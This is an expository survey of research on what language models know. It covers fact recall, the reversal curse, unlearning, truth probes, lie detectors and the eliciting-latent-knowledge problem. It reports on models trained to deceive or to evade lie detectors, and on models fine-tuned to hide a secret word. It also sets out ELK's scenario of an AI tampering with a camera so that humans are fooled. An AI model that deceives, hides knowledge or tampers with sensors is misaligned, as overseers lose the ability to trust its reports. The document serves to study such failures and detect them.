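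*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on the same four types of question and on a second set of factual questions. These models can answer directly or write out reasoning first. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this count for every model, and in some comparisons nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the second set. Most of these questions need no chain of inference, so the gain probably comes from better recall.

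Some of the gain doesn't depend on what the model writes. On the original types of question, Gemini-2.5-Flash's single-answer accuracy was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Extra steps can therefore let a model's own algorithm reach facts that the model almost never states directly. But the experiment compares two kinds of output, so it doesn't show that a probe would rank these same answers first.

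Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning. The paper suggests that a fact that seems available only inside a model may be one that the right prompt would bring out. *Inside-Out* defines a fact as hidden only if no external function does as well as the probe, and a scorer that uses the right prompt is an external function. If Calderon and colleagues are right, better prompts would close some of the 40% gap.

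## Can a fact be stored in the weights and still be out of reach?

If a model can complete a fact inside its original passage but can't give it in answer to a question, its weights must hold the fact in some form. It is hard to find out why a model trained on the internet fails to answer, because nobody knows how often, or in which words, the training text stated the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies.

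### Facts attached to the wrong words

Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. The employer determines a sixth fact, the city where the person works. In the basic version, each person has one six-sentence biography, with one fact per sentence, always in the same order. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, starts with her birth date and names her employer in the fifth sentence.

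Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the models on all 100,000 biographies, hundreds of times over, until the models predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. They then *fine-tuned* the models, continuing the training on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data.

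The fine-tuned models answered almost every question about the first half and 9.7% of those about the second. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, did best at 33%. A model over five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, failed as well. The result changed only when the researchers varied the biographies:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the second half |
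|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Nearly linear probes on the last layer showed which words the models had linked the facts to. After training on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the birth date, university and other details before it, so the name alone was not enough. After training on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy before the text had stated any of them. When the input was only a person's name,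 the probes' accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers.

The facts were still in the weights. A birth date has 67,200 possible values, which is 16 bits, and the other four independent facts add about 31 bits. For 100,000 people that makes 4.7 million bits, which no short program can produce without the weights. A short program that has the weights probably can, by giving the model a name, letting it recite the memorised biography and reading the employer from the fifth sentence. Measured by K^t, the weights would then contribute almost the whole list, even though a probe on the name finds nothing and the fine-tuned model can't answer.

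Varying one group's biographies also improved accuracy on questions about another group. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed and the fine-tuning included no questions about them. Including questions in the training from the start also helped. With one biography per person and questions about half of the people, models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest.

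Later work has mostly confirmed these results. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings with 20 million people, and *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, also treats varied text as crucial for going beyond memorisation. The largest models seem less sensitive to wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions phrased like the Wikipedia source with natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. But rare facts were still harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages. Rare facts probably appear in fewer wordings, which would fit the biography results, but these models' training data isn't public.

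### Facts that work in one direction

In the biographies, a model could find a fact only from the words that had come before it in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a related failure that paraphrasing doesn't fix. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the original order. A separate group of facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

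When the largest GPT-3 model was given a description, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training. If the name had come first, it was right 0% of the time and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. When it was given a name, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time if the name had come first in training and 0.1% of the time if the description had. The models can still reverse a statement if it is in the prompt.

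Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name him as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

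A program could still use GPT-4 to find the child by asking for the parents of each of the 1,000 celebrities and choosing the celebrity whose parents match. This takes about 1,000 times as many questions, but Levin's measure adds only one bit for each doubling of the running time, so the search adds about 10 bits. The reverse fact is therefore much easier to recover than the input of a one-way function, though not with a single question.

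The strength of the effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. But filling in blanks doesn't always help, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained this way couldn't answer most questions about the biographies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping pieces such as names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

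By 2026 the gap in the strongest models was smaller. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and that reasoning before answering cut the difference from 9 points to 2. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't settle whether the weights store the reverse association, because a multiple-choice question includes the name. The model can start from "Tom Cruise" and check his mother in the easy direction, just as the codebreaker could check whether p divides N without being able to find p.

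### Never stored, or stored and not recalled

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) attributes factual errors to memory that either doesn't cover a fact or covers it too coarsely for correct recall. A model with B bits of memory for M independent facts, each with K possible answers, must get some of them wrong if B/M is less than log₂ K, even if it has seen them all. The biographies fit neither case, because the model had room for the facts but attached them to the wrong words. An employer chosen from 263 companies takes about 8 bits, and all the facts together take 4.7 million bits, which is little for a network with 124 million weights.

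In Calderon and colleagues' test, a fact counts as stored if the model completes its Wikipedia passage correctly more than half the time. It counts as known if the model also answers each of four questions, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that were stored but not recalled rose to a peak of 40% without reasoning. For GPT-5.2, failures of recall made up over 70% of the errors.

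The test for storage is itself a decoder, so a fact it misses may still be in the weights, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. The test could also count a guess as a stored fact, because a long passage about a person narrows down what can come next. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that the passage doesn't give away.

When training data is public, researchers can check whether it contains the answer to a question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* by searching the 97 million web documents used to train the small nanochat models. They found documents answering 66.2% of 3,610 questions from Google searches and 70.9% of 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages. A model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% and 11.4% of these answerable questions right, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% of the questions for which no such document was found. Well over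 half of its errors were therefore on questions whose answers were in its training data. Its accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in five or fewer. These figures don't show whether the weights stored the facts that the model got wrong.

Some apparent losses of knowledge are only changes in how a model answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly after it. For 77.3% of them, the new answer had the wrong format or length. A prompt with four worked examples recovered the correct answer for 90.0% of the questions.

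### More steps for the same algorithm

When a model reasons before answering, it gets more steps of computation and also new text to work from. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the model meaningless filler, which adds steps but no useful text. The filler improved accuracy. That gain could have come simply from switching the model into its reasoning mode, so they also tried a single "Let me think.", which does that with almost no extra computation. It helped less than the full-length filler. On one set of questions, accuracy rose as they lengthened the filler to about 2,000 tokens and fell beyond that. Filler never matched the model's real reasoning.

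To test whether the content of the reasoning helped, the researchers extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better than with filler of similar length. For example, it named the wrong person as the 10th king of Nepal, but got the right one when the prompt included its own list of the earlier kings. This is expected if the model had learned the kings as a list, with each name attached to those before it, as Anya's employer was attached to her birth date and university.

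Recalling facts this way can also lead the model to wrong answers. On the questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, 71.1% of the answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2% were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions accounted for part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

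Calderon and colleagues have evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves facts rather than inferring them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those that the test classed as not stored. Models don't always use reasoning well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an instruction to think step by step raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, which was already trained to reason, by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved its recall.

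### Looking for a fact that should be gone

A wrong answer is weak evidence that the weights lack a fact, because the error can come from the wording, direction or format of the question, or from too few steps. A failed probe is also weak evidence. The probe for employers, applied just after the person's name, was correct only about 2% of the time, though the weights held nearly every employer. A failed decoder rules out only decoders of the same family, and because K^t is hard to compute, there is probably no efficient general way to search all short, fast decoders.

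Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define ignorance without naming a decoder. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948, and the training text had said so. If the weights would be no different in any predictable way, they hold no information about the year. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U an *unlearning* method, which changes a model to make it lose certain knowledge. U has removed the fact if and only if

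I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The weights vary here because the answer differs between imagined training runs. The definition uses Shannon's measure, so it would count even an encrypted copy of the year as information. Deeb and Roger accept that this may be stricter than safety requires.

One experiment tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, using sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. It applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, so if the model recovers them, they must have been in the weights.

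Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They compared the unlearned models with the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, every method that left other abilities nearly intact produced a model that reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing, which gets 25% of four-way questions right. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 70%, while a model that had lost all the facts would still score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 31%.

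This arithmetic matters for the one case where retraining did not recover most of the facts. Deeb and Roger had fine-tuned the model on randomly invented birthdays, and for two of the three unlearning methods the ratio after retraining was below 35%, which is close to guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training, which would make these facts easier to remove.

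If retraining a model on some unlearned facts brings back others, that is strong evidence that the others were still in the weights, but facts that don't return may still be there too. Deeb and Roger note that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some would probably not bring back the others. They tried a milder version by making a model hide some people's birthdays while keeping others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 98% before unlearning, 35% after it and 83% after retraining on some of them.

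### Keeping the facts out of the training text

Another way to make a model ignorant is to never show it the facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They tested the models on a public benchmark of harmless questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They could still use information about biological threats when the prompt supplied it.

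O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the removed subject. Unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining, this teaches the missing facts, so the test measures how much training the model needs to learn them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training.

Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no baseline, since nobody knows how quickly a model should learn a fact that it truly lacks. A model trained on filtered data provides an approximate baseline. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters on medical text. A model whose training left out the medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to gain medical ability as a model needed to regain it after RMU, one of the unlearning methods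 that Deeb and Roger tested. A model whose training left out whole medical documents needed 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model had evidently kept something that made relearning easier.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on filtered text, interspersed with updates to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match the unfiltered model on new medical text, it then needed over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. But its training included medical text, which the filtered model's training left out, so the slower model doesn't necessarily hold less information about medicine. Relearning speed also depends on how easily a network can change. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise disputes that O'Brien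 and colleagues' models recover slowly solely because of the missing information.

We can sometimes prove from a network's training record that its weights don't contain a fact. If a researcher tosses the coins for the 10,000 invented birthplaces only after training has ended, no decoder can get more than about half of them right from the weights, whatever its computing power. This argument doesn't work for real facts, because they are connected to one another. General biology left in the training text may imply some of the removed facts, and a filter can miss documents, so O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Gu and colleagues' search could also have missed answers, since it looked at only the 100 best-matching documents for each question.

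## Whose knowledge does a decoder report?

Suppose a decoder reads a network's hidden state and names Canberra as Australia's capital. The network may have supplied the fact, or the decoder may have learned it in its own training. The decoder may also be reading the network's estimate of what people would say, which is correct here because most writers name the right capital. All three sources give the same answer on questions that people usually get right, so the decoder's accuracy on those questions doesn't show which source it used.

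### A truth probe without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements learns partly from the person who labelled them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked without labels for what a network treats as true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

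For each yes/no question they write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and store the hidden state at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two states is the final word. To remove it, they subtract the average of all "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

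(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 in that case. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of questions is the "Yes" group, so Burns and colleagues report accuracy under the better of the two labellings, which is at least 50% even for a useless probe.

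They tested six models on ten sets of questions and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nearly all of the sets. For the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The models' own outputs scored 62.8%. Shifting the threshold to balance the two answers raised that to 67.2%, which closed about half of the gap between the outputs and CCS. Villuri and colleagues later made the same correction on their logic task.

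Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers in front of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most models, so this comparison depends on a single model.

### Other features fit equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature of the questions. Suppose h is any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if it has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives the same answers as h, and it has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, because its two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero.

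Their second theorem takes a trained probe and an arbitrary list of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The first term of the loss doesn't change, because p⁺ + p⁻ stays the same distance from 1. The second term doesn't change either, provided it is first corrected to treat values near 0 and values near 1 alike. So for any list of answers, every probe has a counterpart that gives those answers and has the same corrected loss.

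The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute such a rule from hidden states, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using movie reviews that the probe had to sort into positive and negative. They ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert everyone agrees with, then gave her opinion of the review, also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt never stated her answer to the last question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights,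 predicted her wrong answer for companies and did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the probe tracks Alice's opinion. When the prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "I think it is positive", a probe could succeed by detecting that the two words match. The effect was also weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her view several times. Consistency seems to contribute little to CCS, since a standard method that ignores the loss and takes the direction along which the pairs differ most made similar predictions.

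Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, but they can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. On scientific facts, a subject missing from the training data, the probes were right 81–83% of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to 53–60%.

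Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs of plain and negated sentences. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to recognise negation. In the last layer, it gave plain sentences an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, which satisfies the consistency requirement almost perfectly.

They argue that stricter consistency rules wouldn't solve the problem. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to one, just as the probabilities that it is true and that it is false do. Labels don't separate the two properties either, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and most people believe those. A probe that detects what people believe would score well on such a dataset.

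### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

To detect lies, a researcher needs examples where the network says one thing but holds another to be true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The label therefore depends on the model's own answers as well as on the researcher's facts. But the dataset covers only facts that the model states when asked plainly, so it excludes what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

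Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. One was a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, one used output probabilities, and two were probes. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to check those beliefs. On these models, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney selected beliefs that show up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

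Asking the model directly remains hard to beat. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog in 2025 that a model asked to classify whether its own statements were truthful reached an average AUC of 0.82. The best technique, which put the same question to a model trained for honesty, reached 0.88.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a probe for falsehood may miss. Training can also defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's own method, and recommends that auditors use the method alongside other checks.

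### Translating the network or predicting the judge

People can label training data only where they can judge the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how a decoder trained on such data behaves where people can't judge the answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the *predictor* takes the first part of a camera video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. A predictor that gets this video right must represent the tampering in some way. The researchers therefore train a decoder, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations so simple that people are sure of the answer.

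At least two kinds of reporter fit these data perfectly. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and translates them into human terms. A *human simulator* reads only the actions and the video from that state, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Both give the right answer wherever people do, so they have the same training loss, and V-information measured on these data can't distinguish them. They differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the reporter matters most. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes.

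Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who operates the vault can label tricks that would fool an observer, because he knows what he did. But a reporter that simulates the best possible human reasoning about the video would also get these cases right, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

The alternative is to add a penalty that favours the translator when both fit. A penalty on complexity does this only while the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons, so its size depends only on the person. The translator has to locate only a few concepts, but it grows more complex the more the predictor's description of the world differs from ours. If the predictor keeps track of atoms, the translator must spell out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. For a large enough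 predictor, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator. The code length that Voita and Titov measure penalises complexity in a similar way, so a short code doesn't show whether a probe has learned the translator or the simulator.

A penalty on computing time looks better because the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the simulator has to reason about each video from scratch. However, the penalty works only if the training questions are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. A question that requires decrypting a message without the key, for example, would probably be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of questions exists.

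The table lists three more of their proposals and one, about varied answers, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| Penalise a reporter that | Why this should hurt the simulator | How the simulator could escape |
|---|---|---|
| reads what the predictor computes last | It needs the finished video, and the translator needs only the diamond's location | If a robber first rigs the camera, the state already shows that people will think the diamond is safe, even before he takes it |
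| works with many different predictors | It uses only the video, which many predictors represent in the same way | It can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other, at little cost if the predictor has a short description |
| gives inconsistent answers in similar situations | It reports tampering only when people could see it | It can work out a false story that is consistent |
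| gives answers that vary little | Its answers ignore everything except the actions and the video | It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, and choose among the situations a person would consider possible |

These escapes are thought experiments about simplified predictors. They show that a penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues say their argument about consistency is far from watertight. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst cases at perhaps 50%.

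Language models may make the problem harder. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. The network may therefore already contain an estimate of a judge's answer that a linear probe can read, so the probe doesn't have to simulate the judge itself.

### Decoders that answer in words

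A language model can also serve as the decoder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the network they want to study and train a small set of added weights. The prompt to this copy, the *oracle*, contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add a hidden state v from the studied network to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

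h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then continues its calculation and writes an answer. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, such as the tone it should use;
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after a passage, given the hidden states of up to 20 tokens of that passage.

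The last kind needs no labels, so it can use any text. But these tasks also reward an oracle for reconstructing the text and answering from that. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that hidden states determine their input, so this is possible in principle.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such decoders report more than the input text and their own memory. They trained decoders of an earlier, similar design and asked them for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They then asked the same language model without the added training, giving it only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral 8B, the decoder was right 61% of the time and the model given only the text was right 68% of the time.

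Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy did significantly worse than the decoder in two of six categories (the sports and positions that athletes play) and significantly better in one (the countries that dishes come from). The researchers also set up cases where the decoder knew facts that the studied network didn't, and the decoder often answered from its own knowledge. If the decoder is a copy of the network, the two have the same knowledge, but a correct answer still doesn't show that the fact was in the hidden state.

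Karvonen and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their main tests by changing the network after copying it. One test used 20 models that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been through this fine-tuning, and the prompt didn't contain the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads hidden states. Most of its answers were wrong, but this is good evidence that some of them come from the network. On a second test, where the network followed secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Those instructions were in the prompt in encoded form, so an oracle could in principle have reconstructed and decoded them.

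Work in 2026 accepts much of the criticism. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that text reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations, hidden states from several layers and positions, and training on text that the studied network wrote. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adopts a recipe in which a quarter of the examples train the oracle to predict the studied network's response or the next step of its reasoning. These targets come from the network's behaviour rather than human labels, but an oracle that is a near copy of the network could still predict many of them from the text.

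A decoder can also make the opposite error and miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's silence is weak evidence that a fact is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports another team's finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those on which the samples agree reduces invented answers. It can't show whether an answer came from the hidden state or the oracle's own memory, however, because an oracle answering from memory can give the same answer every time.

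### Controls for each source

To check a truth probe, Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding an irrelevant feature to the prompts at random and testing whether the probe predicts that feature instead of truth. The test data should also differ in form from the training data, as Levinstein and Herrmann's negations do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tests its probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data. These controls extend the idea behind random control tasks to features that might coincide with truth.

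When the decoder is a language model, the basic control is to give the same model only the text, and a stricter one is to give it a reconstruction of the text. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracle the difference between a network's hidden states on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, which removes most of what the prompt itself contributes. The wording of the question needs a control too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and averages the results over both orders of the two options.

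It is hardest to control for the network's estimate of what people would say, because this requires questions that people get wrong and whose answers the researcher knows. One could construct them with the 10,000 invented people by tossing a second coin for each, to decide whether their neighbours think they were born in Porto or Lisbon. A researcher copies the network to serve as the decoder, then trains the original on text that states both facts. She gives the network only a person's name and asks the decoder where that person was born. If all the answers come from one source, she should see roughly these rates of agreement:

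| Source of the answers | Agreement with the true birthplace | Agreement with the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learned about the person | 100% | 50% |
| The decoder's own memory | 50% | 50% |
| The network's estimate of what people would say | 50% | 100% |

The first result would show that the decoder reports the network's facts about these people. The decoder might still behave differently on questions nobody can check, such as whether the vault's camera shows the real diamond.

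## Which decoder family should define what a network knows?

Controls can show where a decoder's answers come from, but a researcher must choose a decoder before testing it, and a different choice may give a different result. She can't avoid the choice by allowing every decoder, because a powerful enough decoder can compute the answers itself.

### Reading chess moves off a waterfall

Philosophers met this problem when they asked whether a computation means anything without an observer. Each starting state of a waterfall leads to a different final state. Suppose we number three starting states 1, 2 and 3, and want the waterfall to turn 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. We only have to label their final states 3, 1 and 2, in that order. With enough states and the right labels, we can describe the waterfall as turning chess positions into good moves. John Searle and others took this to show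 that the meaning of a computation depends on whoever interprets it.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagines someone trying to win a chess game using a waterfall. She would need a program that turns a position into a starting state of the waterfall and the final state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that this program would have to work out the move on its own, so one could remove the waterfall and have an equally good chess player that needs about as much time and memory. He doesn't prove this, but it would explain why labeling the waterfall's states as chess positions and moves seems like cheating.

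Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty when they defined the hardest problems in P, the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They call a problem in P hardest if a solver for it would let a weaker machine, for instance one whose memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length, solve every other problem in P. The machine has to be weaker because a polynomial-time machine could solve every problem in P without the solver, so every problem would count as hardest. Aaronson draws the general rule that a claim of equivalence between two computations has content only if we can translate between them with means too weak to solve either problem.

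A decoder should be too weak to answer the question without the network being studied. How weak it should be depends on the question. No decoder can compute birthplaces that were assigned to invented people by coin toss, so even a very powerful one is suitable if it hasn't seen the answers. Almost any small neural network can compute an XOR, so a decoder for that question should be weaker.

### Any network, any algorithm

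Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the waterfall problem in a method that many researchers use to show that a network runs a particular algorithm. Take the prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such prompts first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other one. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher does the following:

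1. She runs the network on two prompts and stores a hidden state from each.
2. She applies an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites each state as a new list of numbers. She reserves some of these numbers for the algorithm's variable, here the giver's place in the order.
3. She copies the reserved numbers from the second list into the first, reverses the map, and lets the network finish its calculation from the altered state.
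4. She checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would if someone had changed the variable.

The share of cases in which the answers agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. She trains the map to maximize this accuracy, then measures it on new prompts. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the underlying definition doesn't require this.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on which maps are allowed, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that gives the same answers. They assume mainly that different inputs produce different states at every layer, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. The first assumption means the input can be recovered from a state, and with it the value the algorithm's variable would have. The second means that, after the swap, there is always a state from which the remaining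 layers produce the required answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 to 410 million parameters, only those with 160 and 410 million learn to name the right person. Yet with a neural network as the alignment map, accuracy was perfect for models of every size with random weights. The map had evidently learned the task itself, and the untrained network did none of the computation.

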